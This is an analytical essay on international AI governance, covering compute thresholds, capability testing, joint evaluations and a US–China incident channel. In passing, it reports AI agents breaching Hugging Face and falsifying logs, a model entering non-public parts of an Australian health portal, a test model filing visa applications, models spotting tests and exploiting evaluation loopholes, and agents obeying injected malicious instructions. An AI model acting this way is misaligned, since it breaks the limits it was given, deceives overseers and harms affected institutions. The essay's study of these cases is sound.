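The definition of an AI system fits institutionalists' expectation well. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The OECD had defined the term differently in 2019, and it revised its definition in November 2023. The revised definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. EU legislators dropped the list and adopted nearly the same wording in the final Act of 2024. The Council of Europe's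 convention follows the OECD even more closely.

The shared definition helps determine which products fall under the AI Act, so a company that sells a borderline program in Europe has to consider whether the program "infers" anything. But the OECD's influence on EU law is hard to isolate, because most EU states are also OECD members and the two negotiations overlapped. Governments also gave up little by agreeing, because a definition leaves each of them free to decide what its law requires.

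Parties that adopt the same definition can still interpret it differently. In February 2025, the European Commission issued guidance that excludes some simple software, including basic data processing, from the EU AI Act's definition. Other parties to the Council of Europe's convention need not follow that guidance. A 2020 definition in American law resembles the OECD's earlier version and did not change when the OECD revised its own.

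### Counting operations

Thresholds divide governments more than definitions do, because they determine which companies have duties. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A developer whose general-purpose model passes that figure must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft.

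Governments chose computation partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion adjustable values and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computation on such grounds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

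Governments use the same unit but set different thresholds, so Llama 3.1 was above the European threshold and below the American one. Both thresholds are powers of ten, which makes them easy to remember and copy. Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the number was familiar enough that California used it again that September, in a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

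Computation has been less reliable as a measure of danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion values for each fragment. For 14.8 trillion fragments, the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's figure. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests. Developers have also improved models by letting them calculate for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI's newer model needed less computation than its predecessor. Sara Hooker had already argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain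 and changes quickly.

A fixed threshold can also catch too much. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, they become ten times larger in about twenty months. A threshold that covered only one or two models when legislators chose it will soon cover dozens. The Commission can amend the European threshold and can designate models below it, but every revision gives governments and companies another chance to bargain. A threshold must be revised regularly to remain a useful measure of risk, but revising it weakens it as a focal point, which depends on people expecting it to stay the same.

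### Names without thresholds

The term "frontier AI" has spread widely, but with less effect. Researchers and companies were already using it when Britain chose it for the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, defining it as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. This definition never goes out of date, but it gives no test for whether a particular model qualifies, and a model can leave the category because a competitor releases a better one. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies each promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. The term gave the summits a subject, and California then attached legal consequences to it by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

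Washington and Beijing still use different names for the dialogue they announced in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he says "artificial" means fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump wants it in all American documents. In late November, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) called the American testing institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, kept the older term after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

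By itself, this mismatch does little harm. Officials who know that two names refer to the same thing can work together as easily as if they had one, so the payoff for choosing different names is well above zero. The name "superintelligence" is risky because it already has a narrower meaning, a system far more capable than people in almost every field. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for AI in general, then quotes an essay by a Meta executive about keeping control of a "superintelligence" a thousand times smarter than humans. Neither government has said which incidents it would report, so an official who took the narrower meaning could conclude that the "SI" incident channel didn't cover a criminal's misuse of an ordinary model.

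The phrase "under human control" has spread further. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain so, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used almost the same words eleven days later. VOA also reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks includes it. Involvement is a weaker promise than control, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, without details. He told NBC that the two had agreed guardrails would be good "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions,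 according to HuffPost Greece.

### Who chooses the focal point

In the game, A gets 3 and B only 2 if X prevails, so each government has reason to fight over which definition becomes focal. Krasner made this objection in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that governments negotiating over radio frequencies and telecommunications readily saw that they needed common rules but disagreed about which ones, and that power decided the outcome. A powerful state can determine who takes part, change the payoffs by linking other issues, or move first. If A writes X into law and will not change it, B can only follow and get 2 or refuse and get 0. Where powerful states did not need others' cooperation, as in observing foreign territory by satellite, Krasner found no regime.

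Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that conflict over the division of gains can make institutions more useful, because the parties will keep arguing until someone makes one bargain stand out. An institution can also soften the conflict by having A's definition prevail on one issue and B's on the next, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5.

The reply rebuts the claim that focal points are worthless to the weaker side, but it does not show that the weaker side will accept one. Let q be B's estimate of its chance of winning Y by holding out. If failure means no common definition, B expects a payoff of 3q from holding out and should do so when q is above two-thirds. If failure only returns both sides to guessing, B expects 3q + 1.2(1 − q) and should hold out when q is above four-ninths. Governments will fight longer over the terms when they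 have less to lose from a failed negotiation. Krasner's argument is therefore better than Keohane's at explaining which standard governments adopt, while Keohane's explains why the losing side may still be glad to have a common standard.

### Britain's proposal to the G20

Burnham hopes to create a focal point deliberately. At the UN in September 2026, he said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). He offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 30 November, he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about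 risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

So far, none of the four is precise enough for anyone to identify a breach. The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill that would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Governments could converge on "24 hours" but not on "quick". More precise proposals may come from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

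Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its offer to act as a broker is more credible because it has no domestic statute to promote. But Britain also gives up the advantage of moving first, and other governments will have no working British law to copy. The timetable is also slow. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

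The larger difficulty is that a focal point helps only governments that would rather have some common standard than none. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". Suppose the United States values a standard in its own wording at 3 and one in Britain's wording at 2. If it values having no international standard at 2.5, it will accept its own text but reject Britain's. If it values having no standard at more than 3, it will reject any wording.

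British officials may therefore begin with the governments that are willing. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a report by Politico, quotes a person familiar with the discussions who recommends something like a "coalition of the willing". The same report predicts private talks rather than any substantial move in Miami. A text that middle powers adopted could spread later, as the OECD's definition did, especially if companies found it convenient to follow one standard in many markets. But Trump has described his guardrails with Xi as something for "the two of us". If Washington and Beijing agree on definitions first, the rest of the G20 will be in B's position and will have to choose between a standard they did not write and no common standard with the two countries that matter most.

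## Information about what rivals' AI systems can do

Governments that agree on a threshold still need to know whether a rival has already crossed it. Suppose Washington and Beijing consider promising to hold back any model that can carry out a major cyberattack without human help. If Washington fears that a Chinese laboratory already has such a model, it refuses because it expects the promise to keep the United States behind, and it builds faster. Beijing sees this and does the same, so both may end up racing as a precaution even though neither wanted to.

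The American "missile gap" began with a similar fear. In the late 1950s, US intelligence officials forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped them lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was even lower. Soviet statements had not helped, because Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

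A government that is behind may exaggerate its AI capabilities to deter its rivals, while one that is ahead may play down its lead to avoid alarming them. AI companies also have reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors and customers. If a rival would make a claim whether or not it was true, the claim should not change anyone's mind.

### A test that changes a decision

Suppose that a state loses 1 unit by racing, in money and neglected safety work, and 4 units if it does not race and its rival already has the capability. If p is the state's estimate of the probability that its rival has the capability, it expects to lose 4p by not racing, so it races if p is 25% or more. Its initial estimate is 30%, so it races even though it thinks its rival probably does not have the capability.

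An institution now offers a test that detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. In 100 such situations, the results would on average be:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival has the capability** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Rival lacks it** | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| **Total** | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Of every 100 rivals tested, 69 test negative, and only 6 of those have the capability. After a negative result, the state therefore puts the chance that its rival has the capability at about 9% and stops racing. After a positive result, it puts the chance at 77% and keeps racing, with better reason than before.

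Without the test, the state always loses 1 unit. With it, the state loses 1 unit in 31 of every 100 cases and 4 units in each of the 6 cases that the test misses, an average of 0.55. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.45 units to have the test. Keohane expected this kind of demand for information to lead governments to build institutions. A rival without the capability also has a reason to let the testers in, because they will clear it nine times out of ten.

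### How much trust the test needs

This assumes that the state trusts the test. A rival could submit a weaker model than its best, or train a model to do badly on tests. The testers could also be working for the rival. If the state suspects any of these, it will think the test detects the capability in fewer than 80% of the rivals that have it.

A negative test result can stop the state from racing even if the state has some suspicion that the rival would cheat. If the state thinks a rival with something to hide would fool the test half the time, the detection rate falls to 40%. A negative result then lowers its belief to 22%, which is enough to stop it from racing. If it thinks such a rival would fool the test three-quarters of the time, the detection rate is 20%, its belief falls only to about 28%, and it keeps racing. With 10% false alarms, the detection rate must be above 30% for a negative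 result to stop the state from racing.

A state's initial level of fear also matters. A state that starts at 60% will still be at 25% after a negative result from a test it trusts completely, and will keep racing. Testing is therefore more useful between governments that are unsure about each other than between those that already expect the worst.

AI models can make a test less reliable even if everyone involved is honest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models are distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

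### Three joint testing exercises

The International Network has run three joint exercises that could help its members develop a trusted test.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models, one open and one closed, for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for cybersecurity |
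| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking tasks | Tasks for AI agents involving fraud, sensitive information and hacking |
| **Languages** | Fourteen, in one of the three tests | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| **Participants** | The US, the UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and the US helped with the cybersecurity work | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK |

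The November 2024 pilot showed how easily honest testers can get different results. Three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's institute at first recorded 89.9% correct answers, while Britain's recorded 94.8% and the United States' recorded 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

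On the reading test, the institutes chose different instructions for the model. The American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a treaty had set its threshold at 80, the same model would have crossed it only in the American test. A government that wanted its model to look harmless could get a low score by putting little effort into the testing.

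In February 2025 the Network turned to testing models in different languages, and its members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against prompts designed to bypass them. Another AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked its grades. These speakers found errors that weren't visible in the automated results, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members had also agreed on common instructions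 for the cybersecurity tests before starting, which saved time when they reviewed the results.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some requests were openly harmful. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, or the agent had to notice a risk, such as a password among tweets it was supposed to post. The larger of the two models behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average, and the smaller in 23%. The best results in the earlier conversational tests were around 99%.

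These pass rates measure competence as well as danger, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The researchers also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

The automated judges that graded the agents were not reliable enough to replace people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. In the cybersecurity part, which Britain, the EU and Australia ran, software faults affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. Doubling the text the agents could process produced almost no further successes, but the testers warned that a tight limit on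 text could hide what a stronger model can do. Lenient judges, faulty software and tight limits can all lead testers to miss a capability, so correcting these problems raises the detection rate in the worked example.

But governments learned little from the exercises about who was ahead. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the July exercise was mainly aimed at improving testing methods, "not ranking models". Most of the models had weights (the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour) that anyone could download. The methods may one day help a government assess a rival's best model, but the members would first need access to it.

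### What evaluators agreed on

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions about evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and check the results for faults. Members also agreed that evaluators should report each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings clear to policymakers, choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and consider different languages and cultures.

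The open questions were whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when resources are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems rather than just models. Disclosure is the hardest of these questions for rivals to settle. If testers publish everything needed to repeat a test of whether an AI system will help someone make biological weapons, they may also show readers how to get that help. If they leave out the details, a suspicious government cannot check the result.

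According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute later proposed a compromise of being as transparent as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards. That may be enough among allies, who can show each other the withheld material in private, but it is less reassuring to a government that thinks the other side is hiding something.

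In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance explains how to select existing tests, draw out a model's abilities and find errors in the code. It does not cover agents, deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, or how to interpret the results. A government worried about a rival's AI would need most of these. The Network's members plan to work on agents next.

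### Reports by scientists from many countries

The *International AI Safety Report* involves more countries than the Network. Governments commissioned this expert report at Bletchley Park, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 people write it and decide its content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback on a draft, but they do not nominate the writers. The report lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list but the United States is not, although many of the writers work at American institutions.

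This arrangement makes it harder for a government to remove an unwelcome finding, but the report is not neutral in every respect. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and the companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no leading Chinese developer. The report summarises existing evidence and involves no testing of rivals' unreleased models, so it can provide little information about a capability that a company has kept secret.

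The UN's 40-member scientific panel has two members from each of the main rivals, the United States and China. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, told The National that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus (*UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This makes the findings harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, but it also makes the panel slower to report a new capability while evidence for it is still limited.

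The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that there is little independent testing of AI systems. It describes the institutions that could assess capabilities and risks as "embryonic" and says most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relayed the panel's main findings without disputing them. This is weak evidence that Beijing accepts the panel as fair, because those findings did not single out China.

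In September 2026, the panel published its first brief on a particular event, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. Scientists from both countries could therefore sign an assessment of an American company's failure in the same year it happened. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

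### One government's tests of another's models

Governments can also test foreign models without an international body. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a member of the Network, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on one of the DeepSeek models were, on average, twelve times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

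Chinese officials have an obvious reason to discount a report that Lutnick used to promote American products. But they can check parts of it, because DeepSeek released the models' weights and anyone can rerun the public benchmarks. The evaluation mainly helped the Americans, who learned more about a competitor. Chinese officials already had better access to the Chinese models, and they learned nothing about what American companies were withholding.

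Beijing would need credible evidence about the best American models before it gave up precautionary racing, and an American report that found no dangerous capabilities would probably not be enough. If Chinese officials start from the same 30% and think the American centre would disclose a dangerous American capability only one time in five, such a report will not stop them racing. They would have less reason to suspect propaganda if the centre announced that an American model had failed a safety test, because that would embarrass its own government.

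The centre has also described its work in the Network in terms a rival would find hard to trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre aims, among other things, to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese official could accept the Network's advice on statistics but still doubt its members' verdict on an American model.

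China is not a member of the Network and took no part in any of the three exercises. Better methods could still help if Chinese testers adopted them, since both sides could then compare their results on models that anyone can download. But the most worrying models may be ones that no outsider can obtain. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, for example, a Chinese institute could not download it and run the Network's tests.

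Allies have occasionally gone further. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Those tests required the companies' consent. In 2026, the White House temporarily blocked even Britain's access to new American models. A similar arrangement with China would have to overcome the fear that testers would learn how to copy or attack the model.

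### Whether publishing findings speeds up racing

Some researchers think that more information could make AI development more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to be first to build a very powerful AI, where each team could go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger increased as the teams learned more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect safety than one that can only guess.

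The worked example can produce the same effect. Suppose the state's initial belief is 20% instead of 30%. It does not race without a test, but a positive result raises its belief to 67% and it starts racing. This happens 24% of the time, and a third of these positive results are false. The state is still better off by its own reckoning, because its average loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but after a positive result its rival faces a race that would not otherwise have started. For a state that starts at 30%, the same test reduces the chance of racing from 100% to 31%.

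The usual reply is therefore strongest where governments are already racing. The leading American and Chinese companies already advertise their best scores, so an institute that confirms a score may add little to the alarm, while one that shows a claim to be exaggerated may reduce it. Without the institute's findings, governments would have to rely on their own worst-case guesses and the companies' advertisements.

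But information that reassures one side can alarm the other. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. Historians often count the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. The Americans also kept building after they knew they were ahead, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate information had removed the original reason for the arms race, but by then both governments had other reasons to continue it.

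Findings about dangers that both sides face are less likely to have this effect. Suppose a state concludes from the UN panel's brief that it could lose control of its own agents if it rushes them into use, and this raises its expected cost of racing from 1 to 1.5. The state will then race only if it thinks its rival is at least 37.5% likely to have the capability. If its estimate is 30%, it holds back, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival. If the rival reaches the same conclusion, it also has less reason to race. However, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and a government that thinks its own engineers are more careful than OpenAI's may leave its estimate of the cost at 1.

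## Information about what rivals are doing

A government may know how capable a rival's AI models are without knowing how the rival is using them. Suppose the United States and China have each promised to keep new AI agents off the open internet until testers have examined them. American officials might know how well a Chinese agent can hack but not whether its developer has already connected it to the internet. They can rely on China's promise only if they can find out.

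### Three information problems

Keohane describes three ways in which poor information about partners discourages agreements: asymmetric information, moral hazard and irresponsibility.

Information is asymmetric when one party knows something important that the other does not, as when the seller of a used car knows about its faults and the buyer doesn't. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training exercise. OpenAI could search its own records to find out why, but Australian officials could see only what the model had done on their servers. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher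 quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

Moral hazard occurs when an agreement encourages carelessness. Suppose governments A and B agree to help each other stop escaped AI agents. A can order precautions that cost 3 and reduce the chance of an escape from 40% to 10%. Without B's help, A loses 20 from an escape, so the precautions reduce its expected loss by 0.3 × 20 = 6 and are worth ordering. With B's help, A loses only 8, so the precautions reduce its expected loss by 2.4, which is less than they cost, and A drops them. Cooperation also cuts B's loss from each escape from 10 to 5. But escapes are now four times as likely, so B's expected loss doubles, from 0.1 × 10 = 1 to 0.4 × 5 = 2. B could make its help conditional on the precautions, but it would then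 need to know whether A was taking them.

Irresponsibility, in Keohane's sense, means making promises one cannot carry out, even sincerely. A government might promise to warn others within a day whenever an AI agent from one of its companies misbehaves abroad. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that a test model from Anthropic submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the company detected the incidents only in late September. No government could give a one-day warning of an incident that its own company took four months to notice. Just as banks check whether borrowers can repay, a government that depends on a partner's warnings would have to check whether the partner's companies monitor their agents.

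### Reports and verification

Governments can learn what a party has done from its self-reports or from third parties such as victims, whistleblowers and outside testers. Verification means comparing a party's claims with evidence it could not easily have faked.

VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health data portal, while OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. To verify OpenAI's statement, inspectors would have to compare the company's records with the portal's.

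Third parties can also make self-reports more likely. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to notify others of such accidents. The convention relies on self-reports, but a state that does not report an accident knows its neighbours may measure the radiation anyway. An escaped AI agent, by contrast, may leave traces only in computer logs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs.

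### False alarms

Any method of checking will sometimes signal a breach when there isn't one. If a monthly check does this 5% of the time, an innocent party has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. If two innocent parties check each other, the chance that at least one is falsely suspected during the year is 71%.

When breaches of an agreement are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a party breaks its promise in 1% of months, and a monthly check detects 80% of breaches but also raises a false alarm in about 5% of the months without one. Over 1,000 months, the check would detect eight of the ten breaches and raise about fifty false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. A government that retaliated after every alarm would usually be punishing a partner that had kept its word.

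A state could wait for two alarms in a row before accusing a rival of cheating. If the errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a false accusation within a year to under 3%. But they may not be independent. If the check measures a data centre's electricity use, a new cooling system could set off a false alarm every month until somebody explains the change. Waiting also lets a real breach continue for at least another month, and slower detection makes cheating more attractive.

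In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles and created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could ask the other for such explanations. The next year, American intelligence found new silos under construction in Soviet missile fields. New missile silos would have broken the agreement, so American delegates raised the matter in the commission. Soviet delegates replied that the silos were launch-control centres. The Americans kept watching, found evidence that supported this and eventually closed the matter. The commission worked in this case because the Americans could check the Soviet answer against their own evidence.

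### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In its Hiroshima code, the G7 asks AI developers to assess and reduce risks. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited organisations to publish answers to a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. The questionnaire covers how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. It also covers what they disclose about their models and what safety research they support.

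Participation is voluntary. The OECD publishes and analyses the answers but does not audit them. The first participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions, according to WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD concluded from their answers that many were developing better ways to test for risks, that larger technology companies tended to be more advanced, and that few other participants used tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

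Twenty-five companies published reports in the first year of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, according to an OECD official in Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. In May 2026, the OECD introduced a simpler version of the framework, with more closed questions and different questions for companies that build models, build applications or use other companies' systems. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

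This does not mean outsiders will soon know twice as much about frontier AI, because some of the companies may not fulfil their pledges, and the OECD designed the new version partly to attract smaller firms and firms that only use AI. OpenText (2026), a Canadian data-management company, joined on the day of the launch. In its announcement, the company described its own products at length but did not mention any test of a frontier model.

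The answers also describe what a company usually does. A developer can truthfully report that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, then skip the tests for one model because a competitor is about to release something better. The OECD invites updates only once a year, so the report might not change for months. Closed questions make companies easier to compare but leave less detail to check. The framework is more useful when somebody else knows the facts. For example, an employee who knows that the company skipped a test could compare this with its published claim.

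### The US–China incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 would pass information between the two governments. The idea goes back to the Biden administration (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Bessent has described the channel's purpose in more detail than the official texts. Before the summit, he said the alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ які загрожують нацбезпеці* (2026)). In November, he spoke of each government swiftly notifying the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

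"Serious" does not yet have a defined threshold. Triolo, the consultant who called for domestic reporting rules, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The visa applications would probably meet neither, since Anthropic's model used a public form and did not compromise the State Department's systems.

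Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to run it, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions, but neither government has publicly said who they would be. Economic officials have led the dialogue so far. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the September round, and their teams have prepared the next one through the two countries' trade consultations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

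Public statements do not say what either government must do after an alert. People involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that both governments planned to take up specifics in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. Washington may not want to share much. After the September summit, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was ahead, CBS News reports.

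As of mid-November, there was no public evidence that the channel was operating. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as a channel the two governments planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The presidents met again nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next round of the dialogue, where officials could agree on the missing terms, is on 27 November, according to United Daily News.

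A working channel would still rely on governments to report their own incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has reason to report accidents, and perhaps attacks by criminals, but not its own attacks. A warning about an accident is most convincing if it arrives before the affected country has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely warn its target. Once that country has discovered an intrusion, a guilty government has as much reason as an innocent one to call it an accident.

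Alerts also come only after something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### What companies have to report

Governments rely on companies to tell them about most AI incidents, so a hotline that takes minutes to use saves little time if companies can wait weeks to report an incident or don't have to report it at all.

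The United States has changed its position more than once. In January 2024, the Biden administration began requiring some developers to report safety test results before releasing their models, under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (Axios, *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, 2024). That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring more detailed reports, including the results of tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons (TechTarget, *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*). The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

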